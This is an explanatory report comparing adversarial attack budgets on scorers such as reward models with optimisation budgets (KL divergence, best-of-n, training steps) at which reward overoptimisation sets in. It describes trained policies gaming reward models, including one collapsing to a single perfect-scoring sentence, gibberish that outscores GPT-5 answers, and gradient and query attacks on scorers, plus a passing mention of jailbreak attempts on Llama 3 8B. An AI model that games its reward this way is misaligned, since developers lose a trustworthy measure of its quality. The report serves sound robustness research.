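# Comparing attack budgets with optimisation budgets when estimating how fast scorers break

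## What does it mean for a scorer to break?

A scorer is a model or metric that gives an output a number, which people use as a stand-in for the output's true quality. Image-quality metrics are scorers, and so are reward models, which researchers train on pairs of answers that human raters have compared, so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a language model towards answers people like, needs a grade for every answer the model writes during training. Paying people to grade all of those answers would cost far too much.

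No scorer is right about every output, and researchers measure this weakness in two ways, which give "break" two different meanings. Some attack the scorer by searching for an output with an undeserved score, and count the effort the search took. Others train a language model against the scorer and watch for the point where the model's answers stop improving even though their scores keep rising.

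*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a pair of answers from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on chatbots. The question was who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and the user should check a recent source. The human rater preferred GPT-4's answer. A reward model trained on many such pairs takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Only the difference between two answers' numbers is meaningful.

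The generator, or policy, is the model that writes the answers. Before any optimisation against the scorer, it is called the reference policy. The proxy score is the number the reward model gives an answer. The gold score is whatever researchers treat as true quality in an experiment, which may be human judgement, the correctness of the answer, or a larger reward model's score.

The South African pair also suggests how a scorer can go wrong. GPT-4's answer is correct, but it is also longer and more careful, so this pair alone doesn't show whether to reward correctness or length. Over thousands of pairs, a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

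### A bad answer that outscores a good one

Under attack, a scorer breaks when at least one bad output outscores a good one. For example, an attacker might take a wrong answer about South Africa's president and add a caveat: "As of the last update, the president is Jacob Zuma, but positions change, so please check a recent source." The attack succeeds if the reward model scores this higher than a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa".

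Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, apply nearly this test. They edit a response labelled "rejected" and count a success once it scores above the chosen response to the same prompt. Conveniently, the attacker needs no new gold judgement, because the label came with the data. The test assumes that the edits leave a bad answer bad. Swapping a few characters is probably safe, but swapping words for plausible alternatives is less safe. If changing "Zuma" to "Ramaphosa" corrects the answer, the score ought to rise, yet the test would record a broken scorer.

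Definitions of success vary between papers, and even within one. When Tamber and colleagues insert a stray sentence into a good response, they count any rise in score as a success, which is a much lower bar. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) compared each attack output with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Their target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48. Unreadable strings of tokens from the stronger of their two attacks averaged 43.78, and all 800 beat the corresponding GPT-5 answer. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never won, so an attacker has to search for nonsense that this reward model scores highly.

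Tamber and colleagues allow an attack up to 512 rounds of editing with 256 candidates a round, or about 131,000 scored texts for one response. They warn that smaller budgets can make a scorer look misleadingly strong, so a single success rate is hard to interpret without its budget. An attack-success curve, which plots the share of successfully attacked inputs against the budget, is more informative.

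### An average that moves the wrong way

During training, the generator writes many answers to many prompts, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones a little more likely. No single answer determines the result, so in this report we say a scorer breaks when the generator's average gold score falls while its average proxy score rises.

The standard picture of a scorer breaking comes from Gao and colleagues. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and optimised a generator against them. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The turning point is the optimisation budget at which the gold score peaks. Overoptimisation is optimisation beyond that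 point, which raises the proxy score and lowers the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a matching definition, a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.

The pattern also appears beyond small reward models from 2022. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a cheap language model grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they had both the cheap judge and a stronger one grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score had reached 72% by step 600. Yang and colleagues argue that the stronger judge simply being harsher could not explain this, because a fixed bias would shift all its scores up or down but could not make them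 fall while the cheap judge's scores rise. That seems right, although they admit that the argument does not cover a stronger judge whose errors change as the trained model changes.

Some runs have no visible peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which the gold score may improve throughout, peak and fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the scorer's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trains a legal-reasoning model, accuracy on 84 held-out examples was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, and the proxy reward rose over the same steps. If there was a peak, it came before anyone looked. (Eighty-four examples is not many, but the direction is clear enough.)

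A stricter reader might also object that a generator slightly past its peak is still better than the one training started from. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) takes that view. It uses "reward hacking", the wider name for gaming a scorer, only when true reward drops below that of the starting policy, a threshold that comes later than the turning point, sometimes much later.

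### Why either failure can occur alone

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a toy case to show how one of the two failures can happen without the other. A generator can give three answers to a prompt. Two have probability 0.49 each, with gold scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and a gold score of 0.4. Their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so the worst answer gets the highest proxy score, and an attacker who finds it has broken the scorer.

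On average, though, the proxy looks respectable. It puts the two common answers in the right order, and over the reference policy its correlation with the gold score works out at about 0.88. Now apply best-of-n, which means drawing n answers from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The averages follow from simple arithmetic:

| Answers drawn (n) | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
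|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Selection mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one until the turning point at n = 4, after which it mostly finds the rare bad one. At n = 19 the result is worse than with no selection, and this is the point at which Laidlaw and colleagues would become concerned.

Suppose next that the scorer stays the same, but the generator never writes the third answer and is equally likely to write either of the other two. The attack still succeeds, since the bad answer still has the top score, but the average gold score now rises from 0.75 towards 0.9 and never falls. If the third answer has a chance of one in a billion instead of zero, ten million draws will still lower the average by less than 0.01. A scorer can therefore fail under attack and do no harm in training. An attack succeeds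 if it finds one bad output that the scorer rates too highly, whereas the point where the average gold score starts to fall also depends on how often the generator produces such outputs and how quickly optimisation makes them common.

Conversely, optimisation can break a scorer even when no attack can succeed. For example, three answers could have gold scores of 1, 2 and 9 and proxy scores of 1, 8 and 9. The scorer ranks them correctly, so no attack can succeed. A generator that gives the worst and the best answer equally often averages 5 on both scores. A generator that always gives the middle answer averages 8 on the proxy and 2 on the gold. Moving from the first generator to the second raises the average proxy score and lowers the average gold score, because averages depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and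 colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with an agent that chooses between staying put and a coin flip between two other places. Best-of-n cannot fail this way because it uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning uses their sizes and could stall at the middle answer if the best one is hard to learn.

When a scorer fails only in training, the more common reason is probably that the attack did not search the outputs where the scorer fails. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) lists resistance to attack and good behaviour under optimisation as separate requirements, and its tests of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scorer of mathematical reasoning, show why. Inserting 100 optimised tokens into flawed solutions did not raise the score, which fell from 0.658 to 0.437. Yet when a generator was trained against the scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and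 accuracy dropped to 0%. The generator had collapsed to a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence is a bad output with a perfect score, so the scorer was open to a single-output failure all along, but the attack, which altered existing solutions, did not find it. A failed attack therefore does not show that no such output exists.

### Why anyone would compare the two

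Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They prove that, when every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any scorer in use will therefore be hackable in principle, so the practical question is how much optimisation it can withstand before it breaks.

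Finding the peak in the gold score directly is expensive. The peak can be recognised only after the score starts to fall, so someone has to train the generator past it and pay for gold scores along the way. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the gold judge was a language model rather than a physician, but it still cost 20 times as much as the proxy judge, so they used it only for periodic checks. The whole process has to be repeated for each candidate scorer. An attack needs only the scorer and some answers already known to be bad, and it can be run before any training. If attack results predicted turning points, a developer could discard weak scorers early and would know roughly when to stop training.

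Tamber and colleagues give some reason to hope for this. They describe the generator in RLHF as an adversary that exploits the reward model's weaknesses during training, and on their view an attack does in advance what training will do later. The toy case above gives a reason for doubt. So do Laidlaw and colleagues, who point out that a proxy can be good for the starting policy and still be wrong by any amount on behaviour that policy rarely shows. An attack may find only errors on this rare behaviour.

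Attack budgets and optimisation budgets are also measured in different units. Attack budgets may count iterations, which are rounds of search that each alter the candidate output a little, or queries, which are requests for a score from the scorer. They may also limit perturbation size, which is how far the attacker may move an input from its original form, for instance how many words may change. In training, the budget may be a number of steps, which are updates to the generator's weights, or a KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference policy's, in nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). With best-of-n, the budget is n.

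Researchers could still test a version of this question experimentally. They could run the same attack on several scorers and plot the attack-success curves, then train one generator against each scorer, with the same prompts, training method and gold score, and record the turning points. The first test would be whether scorers that hold out longer under attack also have later turning points. A more ambitious test would be whether someone who had seen only the curves could predict the KL divergence or training step at which the gold score would peak.

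Holding the generator fixed matters because the same scorer can have a turning point with one generator and none with another. The difference may be small between closely related generators. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A run in which the gold score never falls should count as having a turning point beyond the budget. Treating it as missing data would remove the most robust scorers from the comparison. The number of scorers also matters, because three scorers have only six possible orders, and an attack with no predictive value would still get the order right one time in six.

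## What do iterations, queries and perturbation size measure?

These units come mostly from research on image classifiers, models that assign pictures to categories. Researchers in that field look for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the model get them wrong. The algorithms that find these examples also work on a scorer if the attacker aims for a higher score instead of a wrong category.

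Iterations and queries measure how long the attacker searched, while perturbation size measures how wide a range of outputs the attacker may try. How much an attacker can achieve with a given budget of either kind depends on what they can see of the scorer, which might be its gradient, its scores, or only which of two outputs it ranks higher.

### One step inside a ball

Suppose an attacker wants an image-quality metric to give a blurry photograph a higher score, and may change each pixel's brightness by at most ε (epsilon) on a scale from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call the set of permitted images a ball of radius ε around the original, although under this rule it is shaped like a cube. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, explains that such limits assume a small enough change leaves an image's true category the same, so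 the classifier's answer should not change either. For the metric, the assumption is that the photograph stays blurry.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent. The gradient of the score shows, for every pixel at once, whether a little more brightness would raise or lower the score. One iteration moves each pixel a small step in the helpful direction:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇s(xₜ))]

Here s is the proxy score, xₜ is the image after t iterations and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge. (Against a classifier, attackers use the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, in place of s.)

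Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 0.50, with an ε of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01. If the gradient keeps pointing towards more brightness, the pixel moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, then stays at 0.53 however long the attack runs. More iterations can still help, because the best direction for one pixel depends on the other pixels and may reverse as they change, but moving the image outside the ball requires a larger ε.

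In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran this attack on two sets of small images and found that the loss levelled off after a small number of iterations. They also restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball for each of five images, and the final losses were tightly clustered. From this they conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the method as the standard benchmark attack.

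An attacker can apply the same step to text by altering embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts each token (a word or part of a word). But an altered embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary. The attack then shows that the scorer has a weak spot near the original answer, but does not produce text that a person or generator could write.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

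To attack real text, an attacker has to exchange whole tokens or characters. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to use the gradient for this. They represent each position in the text as a row of switches, one for every possible character, with exactly one switch on. Replacing character a with character b turns one switch off and another on, so the estimated change in the score is

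Δs ≈ ∂s/∂x_b − ∂s/∂x_a

where both derivatives refer to the switches at that position. One pass forward through the model and one pass backward give these derivatives for every position and every replacement, and the attacker picks the swap with the largest estimated gain. In one of their examples, a classifier put a news item about the South African township of Soweto under "World" with 57% confidence. After the attack changed "mood" to "mooP", it chose "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

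In text attacks that swap characters or words, perturbation size is the number of swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed their attack to change up to 10% of a document's characters, but it needed to change only 4.18% on average when any wrong answer with at least 50% confidence counted as a success. Rules about which swaps are allowed can restrict the attacker more than the number does. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier by swapping whole words, they required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they could then fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Readers therefore learn little about an attacker's freedom from a limit of two swaps unless the evaluator also gives the rules for a swap.

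Without a gradient, the attacker would have to score every possible single swap. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 such swaps, and a 200-token answer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10 million.

The formula gives only an estimate because it extends the slope at the current text in a straight line, while replacing a whole token is a large jump. The swap that looks best may therefore be poor. A cautious attacker uses the gradient to make a shortlist, scores every text on it, and keeps the best. One iteration then takes as many scorer calls as the shortlist has entries, which can mean 256 calls in the attack by Tamber and colleagues. Some attacks, including several on reward models, also use beam search, which carries several partly altered texts forward at once and multiplies the number of calls again.

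### Searching with scores alone

Many attackers can reach the model only through a service that returns scores, so they cannot compute a gradient. Their effort is easiest to count in queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes queries that return scores from queries that return only the predicted label.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple search of this kind. The search starts by adding random vertical stripes to the image, within the ball. At each iteration it picks a random square of pixels, shifts their colours as far as the ball permits, and queries the model once. It keeps the change if the result is better than the best so far, and otherwise discards it. The squares shrink as the search goes on, and the attack stops at the first success or after a set number of iterations, for example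 10,000. The number of queries is therefore the number of iterations plus one for the starting image.

This is not true of the other attacks. The table gives the most that one iteration of each can require. The figures for attacks on text are based on the 200-character text above and, where the attack uses a beam, a beam width of ten, as in Ebrahimi and colleagues' work.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of one iteration |
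|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Gradient | 1 forward pass and 1 backward pass |
| HotFlip with a beam of ten | Gradient | 10 forward passes and 10 backward passes |
| The same beam search, scoring every swap | Scores | 138,000 forward passes |
| Square Attack | Scores | 1 forward pass |

A budget of "1,000 iterations" could therefore mean a thousand forward passes or more than a hundred million. Counting queries removes that ambiguity, but it counts a query that returns a gradient the same as one that returns a single number, even though the gradient carries far more information. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks that use gradients on standard image datasets generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, while attacks that don't often take orders of magnitude more queries, and more than 100,000 is not unusual.

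Attackers with less access learn even less from each query. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) says that powerful attacks with access to scores can succeed within dozens of queries, compared with thousands for attacks that see only the predicted label. Label-only attacks need more queries because the label stays the same until the attack succeeds, so most queries give the attacker no sign of progress.

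A scorer that revealed only rankings would probably be much easier to attack than a classifier that revealed only labels. The search in *Square Attack* checks whether each change is an improvement but never uses the size of the improvement. An attacker who could learn only which of two answers a reward model scored higher could run the same search by comparing each altered answer with the current best. Hiding the scores would make little difference to that attacker, although it would stop anyone who needed a gradient.

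An attacker with access to gradients should do at least as well as one without, because the attacker can always ignore them. Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of gradient masking when a search without gradients succeeds more often than one with them. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the errors. A scorer could likewise withstand a thousand gradient steps only because its gradients don't help the optimiser find its errors.

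### Building the curve

To build an attack-success curve, an evaluator attacks each input up to some maximum budget and records the budget at which the attack first succeeds. If the attack succeeds on four out of ten bad answers, after 3, 8, 40 and 700 queries, the curve is at 20% after 10 queries, 30% after 100 and 40% after 1,000. For the other six answers, the evaluator knows only that the attack needs more than 1,000 queries, if it can succeed at all.

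The horizontal axis can also show perturbation size. In that case, the evaluator looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each input and sorts the inputs by that distance. Some attacks instead maximise the damage within a fixed size limit, ε, and the evaluator has to run them again for each value of ε. Carlini and colleagues suggest two checks on the result. The success rate should never fall as ε grows, because a larger ε still allows every smaller change. With no limit on ε, the success rate should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the input with one from another category.

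The second check works poorly for scorers because an attacker with unlimited freedom can correct the bad answer, as in the swap of "Zuma" for "Ramaphosa". Under the original labels, the curve would then reach 100% even for a perfect scorer, so someone has to judge the altered answers again when perturbations are large.

Evaluators treat effort differently, generally raising it until success levels off. Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any real attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so the result of an evaluation that stops at 100 mostly reflects where the evaluator chose to stop. They recommend plotting success against iterations until the curve flattens, then doubling the number of iterations to check that success does not rise. This can take a lot of computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) says that strong attacks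 may need a limit of thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately.

A re-evaluation in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much a low cap can hide. The developers of one defence had reported that their image classifier was still right 48.4% of the time under attack, with ε set at 0.01. Starting from the developers' own code, the re-evaluation found the following:

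| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As the developers ran it | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| 250 iterations, with the attack repeated three times per image | 7% |

Running the attack for more than 250 iterations left accuracy at 10%, so by the usual test the attack had converged. Repeating it still lowered accuracy to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, lowered accuracy to 5% in 20 steps, after 20 steps of projected gradient descent to find its starting point. A plateau in accuracy shows that more iterations of the same attack would find few further errors, but it doesn't show that the remaining inputs are safe.

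The cap can also change which model looks stronger. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that the relative robustness of two defences against the same attack can differ with the perturbation budget or the number of iterations. Ranking scorers by resistance to attack in order to predict how they will behave in training therefore requires whole curves of robustness against attack budget. The early part of each curve may matter as much as the final level, because a generator in training also does a limited amount of search.

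### Why the last inputs take so long

The simplest model of a curve assumes that the attacker makes independent attempts, for instance by restarting the whole attack from a new random point each time. If each attempt on an input succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance of failure falls exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with every attempt. This curve describes restarts better than iterations within a run, since each iteration builds on the ones before it.

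But inputs differ in difficulty. Suppose half have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001. The last column shows what would happen if every input had the average p, 0.0505.

| Attempts (k) | Easy half | Hard half | Average success | If every p were 0.0505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

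The mixed group is slower to break because the easy inputs break first. At the start, an attempt on a random input has about a 5% chance of success. After 100 attempts, almost all the unbroken inputs are hard ones, and the chance per attempt has dropped to 0.1%. A similar effect may explain why the extra runs of the repeated attack in the re-evaluation above broke only about three in ten of the images that had survived.

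The doubling test can fail on this mixture. Average success is 52.2% after 50 attempts and 54.8% after 100. With 100 test inputs, that is a difference of two or three successes, so an evaluator could reasonably conclude that success had levelled off at just over half. But with 10,000 attempts, the attack would succeed on almost every input.

It can also make two curves cross. If a second scorer has p = 0.02 on every input, an attacker succeeds on 18% of its inputs after 10 attempts, compared with 33% for the mixed case, so the second scorer looks stronger. After 100 attempts, the second scorer looks much weaker, because the attacker succeeds on 87% of its inputs, compared with 55% for the mixed case.

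Real inputs rarely fall into two groups. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when p varies continuously across problems, using language models that made repeated attempts at mathematics problems. These were attempts to find a correct solution rather than attacks, but the arithmetic is the same. Earlier work had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts k, roughly a·k⁻ᵇ for constants a and b. Once most problems are solved, this logarithm is close to the share still unsolved. The power law was puzzling because the formula for a single problem gives an exponential, which eventually falls much faster than any power law.

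Schaeffer and colleagues studied the Pythia language models' results on 128 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The curve for each individual problem was exponential, as the formula predicts. The power law appeared only in the average, and it came from a heavy tail of problems with very small p. Each of these would be solved quickly once k was large compared with 1/p, but at any given k, p was still too small for this on some problems.

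For example, suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across inputs. The average share of failures after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). Failures fall to 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999, so each tenfold cut takes about ten times as many attempts. If every input had p = 0.5 instead, failures would fall to 0.2% after 9 attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, in general, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of inputs near p = 0 behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ and, under mild conditions, only if it does. An even spread has b = 1. When inputs pile up near zero, b is smaller and progress is slower. With b = 0.5, cutting failures tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts. Without this pattern near zero there is no power law, as in their example of attempts to make Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot model, answer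 harmful requests. Every request in the test set succeeded within the sampling budget, and the average rose faster than a power law.

This suggests a way to estimate the late part of a curve without running all the attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the inputs' single-attempt success rates, then use it to calculate average success at larger k. On synthetic data with a known power law, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the curve. The method is weakest for inputs on which no attempt has worked. After 1,000 failures, an input's single-attempt success rate, p, could be 0.0005 or zero, and the attempts alone cannot distinguish the two. The method counts these inputs and infers their values of p from the assumed shape of the distribution. If some are immune to the attack, the real curve will level off below 100%, and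 a forecast that treats them as merely difficult will overestimate the attack's success.

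## What do KL divergence, training steps and best-of-n measure?

An optimisation budget can be measured in training steps or best-of-n samples, which count the work done, or in KL divergence, which measures how far that work has moved the generator. KL is the usual horizontal axis in charts of turning points because researchers can calculate it for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

### Counting in nats

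Write π for the optimised policy and π_ref for the reference policy. For a given prompt, the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over answers y from π of log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Researchers estimate KL divergence by sampling answers from the optimised policy, calculating how many times more likely each answer is than under the original policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios over answers and prompts. The result is zero if the two policies are identical.

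A nat of KL divergence is easiest to understand for a generator that keeps drawing answers from the reference policy until one meets some condition. As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out, the generator's KL divergence from the reference policy is then the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a reference answer meets the condition. If one in 1,000 does, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Each further nat corresponds to a condition about 2.7 times as rare.

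KL divergence is usually averaged over the optimised policy's answers, so it stays small when that policy drops answers that the reference policy gives. Dropping half of them produces a divergence of only 0.69 nats. If the average were over the reference policy's answers instead, dropping even one would make the divergence infinite. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds both versions for best-of-n. At n = 1,000, the bound is 5.9 nats in the usual direction and 992 nats in the other.

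### Converting n into nats

The formula for best-of-n follows from ranking. Rank all the reference policy's answers by proxy score, and let u be the share of them that score no higher than a given answer. For a random reference answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n keeps the answer with the largest u out of n, which has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), so the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u. For the largest of n draws, log u averages −1/n, which gives

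KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Answers drawn (n) | KL (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion answers per prompt, so best-of-n is practical only for fairly small amounts of optimisation. The formula also doesn't depend on the scorer, so best-of-64 comes to 3.17 nats whether the scorer is excellent or assigns every answer a fixed but random score.

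The formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Its derivation assumes that the n draws are all different answers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound and gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula also overstates the divergence for the toy generator with three answers described earlier. At that generator's turning point, n = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats and the true figure is 0.47.

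The error is usually tiny for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no answer has a probability above δ. At n = 60,000, keeping this bound below 0.01 nats requires every answer to have a probability below about one in 700 billion. This condition probably holds for answers of several sentences but not for answers of two or three words.

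### Fitting the gold score

The main experiment on turning points, by Gao and colleagues, used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. To train the proxies, they had a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts and marked the answer the gold model scored higher as preferred. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained on the rest.

They then optimised a generator, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. They used best-of-n and, separately, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The researchers shifted the scores so that the reference policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold score to a variance of one.

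With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the average gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and can differ between proxies. Roughly, a describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to proxies failing on answers unlike those in their training data, because random noise in the scores would slow the rise in gold score without reversing it. They found that b fell smoothly as proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same a for every proxy size. Someone who has fitted these constants for several small proxies can therefore estimate the peak gold score for a larger one before optimising against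 it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then passed a demanding test by predicting their new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They fitted its constants to the early part of each run and checked them against the rest, but they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula, and they rejected one alternative because it extrapolated worse. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

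Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be quite different. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected as n increased.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
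| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, while the gold score drops and then recovers. The gold model also correctly scores the pothole above the sponge. This method therefore finds a turning point in the larger model's scores, and people might have placed it elsewhere.

### Where the curves turn

The turning point is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, R = a·d − b·d², so the slope is a − 2b·d and the gold score peaks at

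d = a/(2b)

The KL divergence there is a²/(4b²) and the peak gold score is a²/(4b). (A chart caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but this is the position of the maximum, not its height.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and its height is b·exp(a/b − 1). The next table applies these results to made-up constants: a = 1 for both methods, with b = 0.25 for best-of-n and b = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

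| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the turning point | 4 nats (n ≈ 150) | 7.4 nats |
| Peak gold score | 1.0 | 1.36 |
| KL at which the gold score is back to zero | 16 nats (n ≈ 24 million) | 55 nats |
| KL at the turning point if b is 10% smaller | 4.9 nats | 11.5 nats |

The gold score returns to its starting value at exactly four times the turning-point KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, whatever the constants. KL must therefore rise well past the turning point before a generator meets the stricter definition of reward hacking used by Laidlaw and colleagues.

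Turning points are also harder to predict under reinforcement learning, because a small error in estimating the constants can cause a large error in the predicted stopping point. A 10% reduction in b moves the turning point by 23% for best-of-n and by 56% for reinforcement learning, where the turning point depends exponentially on a/b.

Reinforcement learning may not need its own formula, either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested the reinforcement learning formula on three methods that train a generator directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4's judgements of the summaries as the gold score. Quality rose and then fell, as before. The reinforcement learning formula had half the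 error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The two are hard to distinguish over a limited range of d, although they diverge at larger values.

### Why steps don't convert into nats

How far one training step moves the generator depends on the learning rate and other settings. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports an extreme case in language models trained to reuse the same layers several times. In a successful run on school mathematics problems, KL averaged 0.013 over the first 20 steps and 0.084 over the last 20. In four runs with a learning rate of one in a million, KL was still about 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. Those generators had hardly moved, so a flat gold score in such a run would give no information about the scorer.

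Even with fixed settings, KL doesn't grow in proportion to training steps. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A simple case suggests why. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robot policies that add normally distributed noise of fixed size σ to each stage in choosing a movement. The KL divergence between two such policies is the sum of the squared distances between their noise-free outputs, divided by 2σ². Doubling these distances therefore quadruples the KL. If successive updates push a generator in roughly the same direction, the distance grows with the number of steps, and KL grows with the square of that number.

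Suppose a run reaches 1 nat after 100 steps. On this pattern it reaches 4 nats after 200 steps and 9 after 300, so the third hundred steps add five times as much KL as the first. The square root of KL, d, goes 1, 2, 3, so within a single run it is roughly proportional to the number of steps. A developer who has measured KL early in a run can use this to estimate the step at which it will reach a given level.

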